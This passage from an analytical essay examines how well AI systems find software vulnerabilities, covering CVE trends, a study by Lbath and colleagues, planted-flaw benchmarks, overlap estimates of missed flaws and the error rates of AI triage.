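These grades are a clear improvement on comparing press releases, but they can hide some important problems. Mythos Preview gets the top grade on both scales, mainly because outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings in May. Anthropic chose and paid those firms and set the order of review, so calling them "independent" is generous, and the 90.6% is not a rate for everything the model produces. XBOW reaches C1 because 72% of its closed reports were genuine, but that figure includes duplicates. Without them, the rate is 49%, just short of "most".

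The public records show large changes in some measures and almost none in others.

| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of CVE records rated high or critical | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
| Distinct finders credited, January to October | 3,987 in 2025 | 10,326 |
| Severe flaws at least ten years old, reported per month | 2025 level | 6 to 11 times as many from July to October |
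| Median time from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days every year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median time from CVE record to CISA's list of exploited flaws | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 | Within the same range |

The rise in old, severe flaws fits well with claims by Anthropic and others that their models find things people and fuzzers had missed for years. But the age of a flaw is known for only 2 to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel. Also, 70% of the credits went to people or groups that had never had one before. This suggests that finding flaws now takes less expertise, although it doesn't show which tools the newcomers used.

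Very little of this surge can be tied directly to AI. Lbath and colleagues found about 2,600 CVE records that name an AI system as the finder, 268 of them from 2025 and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 records made up less than 3% of all records in each quarter and account for about 4% of the year's increase. The true share is surely higher, because most records, including those for Mozilla's 271 bugs, don't name a tool. The count could also include a few flaws that people found without AI, because the researchers also counted records that credit the company operating an AI system. The study therefore shows when the surge happened but not how much of it AI caused, as its authors acknowledge.

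The steady figures in the lower half of the table are weaker evidence than they look. The time-to-fix sample leaves out advisories that credit an AI system, as well as reports still waiting for a fix. Chrome, however, fixed AI-credited reports in 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 for outside reports in general. CISA can list only attacks that somebody noticed. To explain the lack of change, the authors say that defenders may be coping with more flaws at the same speed, or that attackers may not be using AI at scale yet.

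The study also breaks down Anthropic's November fix rate by whether an outside firm had reviewed the reports. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reviewed reports but only 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Many direct reports were newer or less serious, so human review doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap is still a useful warning, because direct reporting is the obvious way to get around a shortage of reviewers.

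### The flaws that nobody found

All of these figures are based on reported flaws, so they don't measure how many the model missed. A model that reports 100 flaws, all of them real, has the same perfect record whether the program contains 110 flaws or 10,000. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by the share of their output that is correct because the misses in real software are unknown.

The flaws a model misses matter for a lab's claim in two ways. If a model finds most of the flaws in a program, a defender who runs it and fixes those flaws gains real protection from attackers with similar models. If it finds only one in twenty, another model could easily find some of the others. The number of misses also affects comparisons between models, because one model can report more flaws than another simply by searching more software.

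Later discoveries reveal some of the vulnerabilities that earlier searches missed. AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had both missed, but this doesn't show how many more remain.

To measure misses properly, someone has to know in advance which flaws exist. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this by planting flaws in open-source projects and having automated systems look for them. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the finalists detected 86% of the planted flaws in the last round, up from 37% a year earlier. Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI labs, so it has some interest in reporting impressive results, but the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted and the labs had no say in it.

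The 86% appears to be for the finalists as a group, so a single system probably found fewer. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which can depend on odd interactions between distant parts of a program. A system that has seen the original project, in its training data or online, could find a planted flaw by noticing what had changed. Lbath and colleagues treat such results only as supporting evidence, which seems right for judging whether a model can find natural flaws. But planted flaws are still the best evidence available for estimating what it misses. A lab could let an outsider plant some in private code and keep the answers sealed until the search was over.

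The overlap between two searches gives a rougher estimate without planting anything. Suppose one model finds 60 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second model found half of the first one's flaws. If it found about half of all the flaws in the program, there are roughly 100 in total. The two models found 80 between them, so both missed about 20. In practice, two language models will probably find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the 20 should be read as a minimum. A minimum would still be useful, but nobody can calculate it while labs keep their lists of findings private.

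### Letting AI do the checking

AI triage, which HackerOne already uses, is the obvious remedy for a shortage of reviewers. People are certainly slow. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, cite an earlier project in which 43 analysts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours each. At that speed, Anthropic's backlog would take about 150 years of full-time work. (Its findings should go faster, since they come with steps to reproduce them.)

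He and colleagues built a system called TAILOR to try to do this job automatically. It takes a CVE number, collects the public information about the flaw, rebuilds the vulnerable software, and attempts to trigger the flaw. In a test on 200 known CVEs, chosen to include many difficult cases, it reproduced 59% of the flaws in web software and 44% of the others. An earlier system reproduced 428 out of 841, or about 51%.

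All of these flaws were presumably real, so the failures are the system's mistakes. Automated reproduction is therefore good at confirming flaws but bad at ruling them out. If 940 of 1,000 candidates are real, and a tool reproduces half of the real ones and none of the false ones, it confirms 470 flaws and leaves 530 candidates, of which 470 are also real. A lab that rejected those 530 as false would be wrong about 89% of them.

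Triage by judgement, where a model reads a report and assesses whether it is correct, can reject reports, but it wrongly accepts some and wrongly rejects others, as it did in clearbluejar's test of AISLE's scanner. Few error rates for judging bug reports have been published, but Lbath and colleagues list figures for two related tasks. On a benchmark of fixes for known flaws, a model's verdicts matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. In one test of sorting alerts about possible attacks, models missed at least 40% of the real ones. Neither figure applies directly to vulnerability reports, but both suggest that people need to measure these systems' error rates before relying on them.

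The problem gets worse when a lab's model checks its own work, as happened in Anthropic's searches. If 60 of 1,000 reports are false, an independent checker that catches nine out of ten false reports leaves six. A copy of the model that wrote the reports may misread the code in the same way, and if it catches only two out of ten, 48 remain. In both cases the lab could truthfully say that a second check had confirmed its findings.

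Even the November study has a version of this problem, because Lbath and colleagues used Claude models to read and score most of their evidence, including the evidence about Claude. When two of the authors scored 16 of the results themselves, they agreed with the Claude system on the level of autonomy in only ten. After they gave it more explicit rules and had it score everything again, they agreed on 15. This improvement is only partly reassuring, because the system was by then following the authors' own rules. But they reviewed every result by hand and published how often they disagreed, which is more than most companies do with AI triage.

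Where possible, the check should be mechanical, such as AddressSanitizer or XBOW's browser test. Any model can then write the test, as long as somebody else runs it on unmodified software. For logic flaws, a model from a competing lab is a better checker than another copy of the model that found them, though models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

AI triage would also work well with the random audit. Suppose a model sorted the 31,590 unreviewed candidates and accepted 28,000 of them. People could then check 400 random candidates from the accepted pile and 400 from the rejected pile. If 380 of the first group and 40 of the second were real, about 27,000 of the 31,590 would be real. The public would also know the model's error rates, which would be 5% among the candidates it accepted and 10% among those it rejected. At their recent pace of 20 reviews a day,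 the firms could do all 800 in 40 days.
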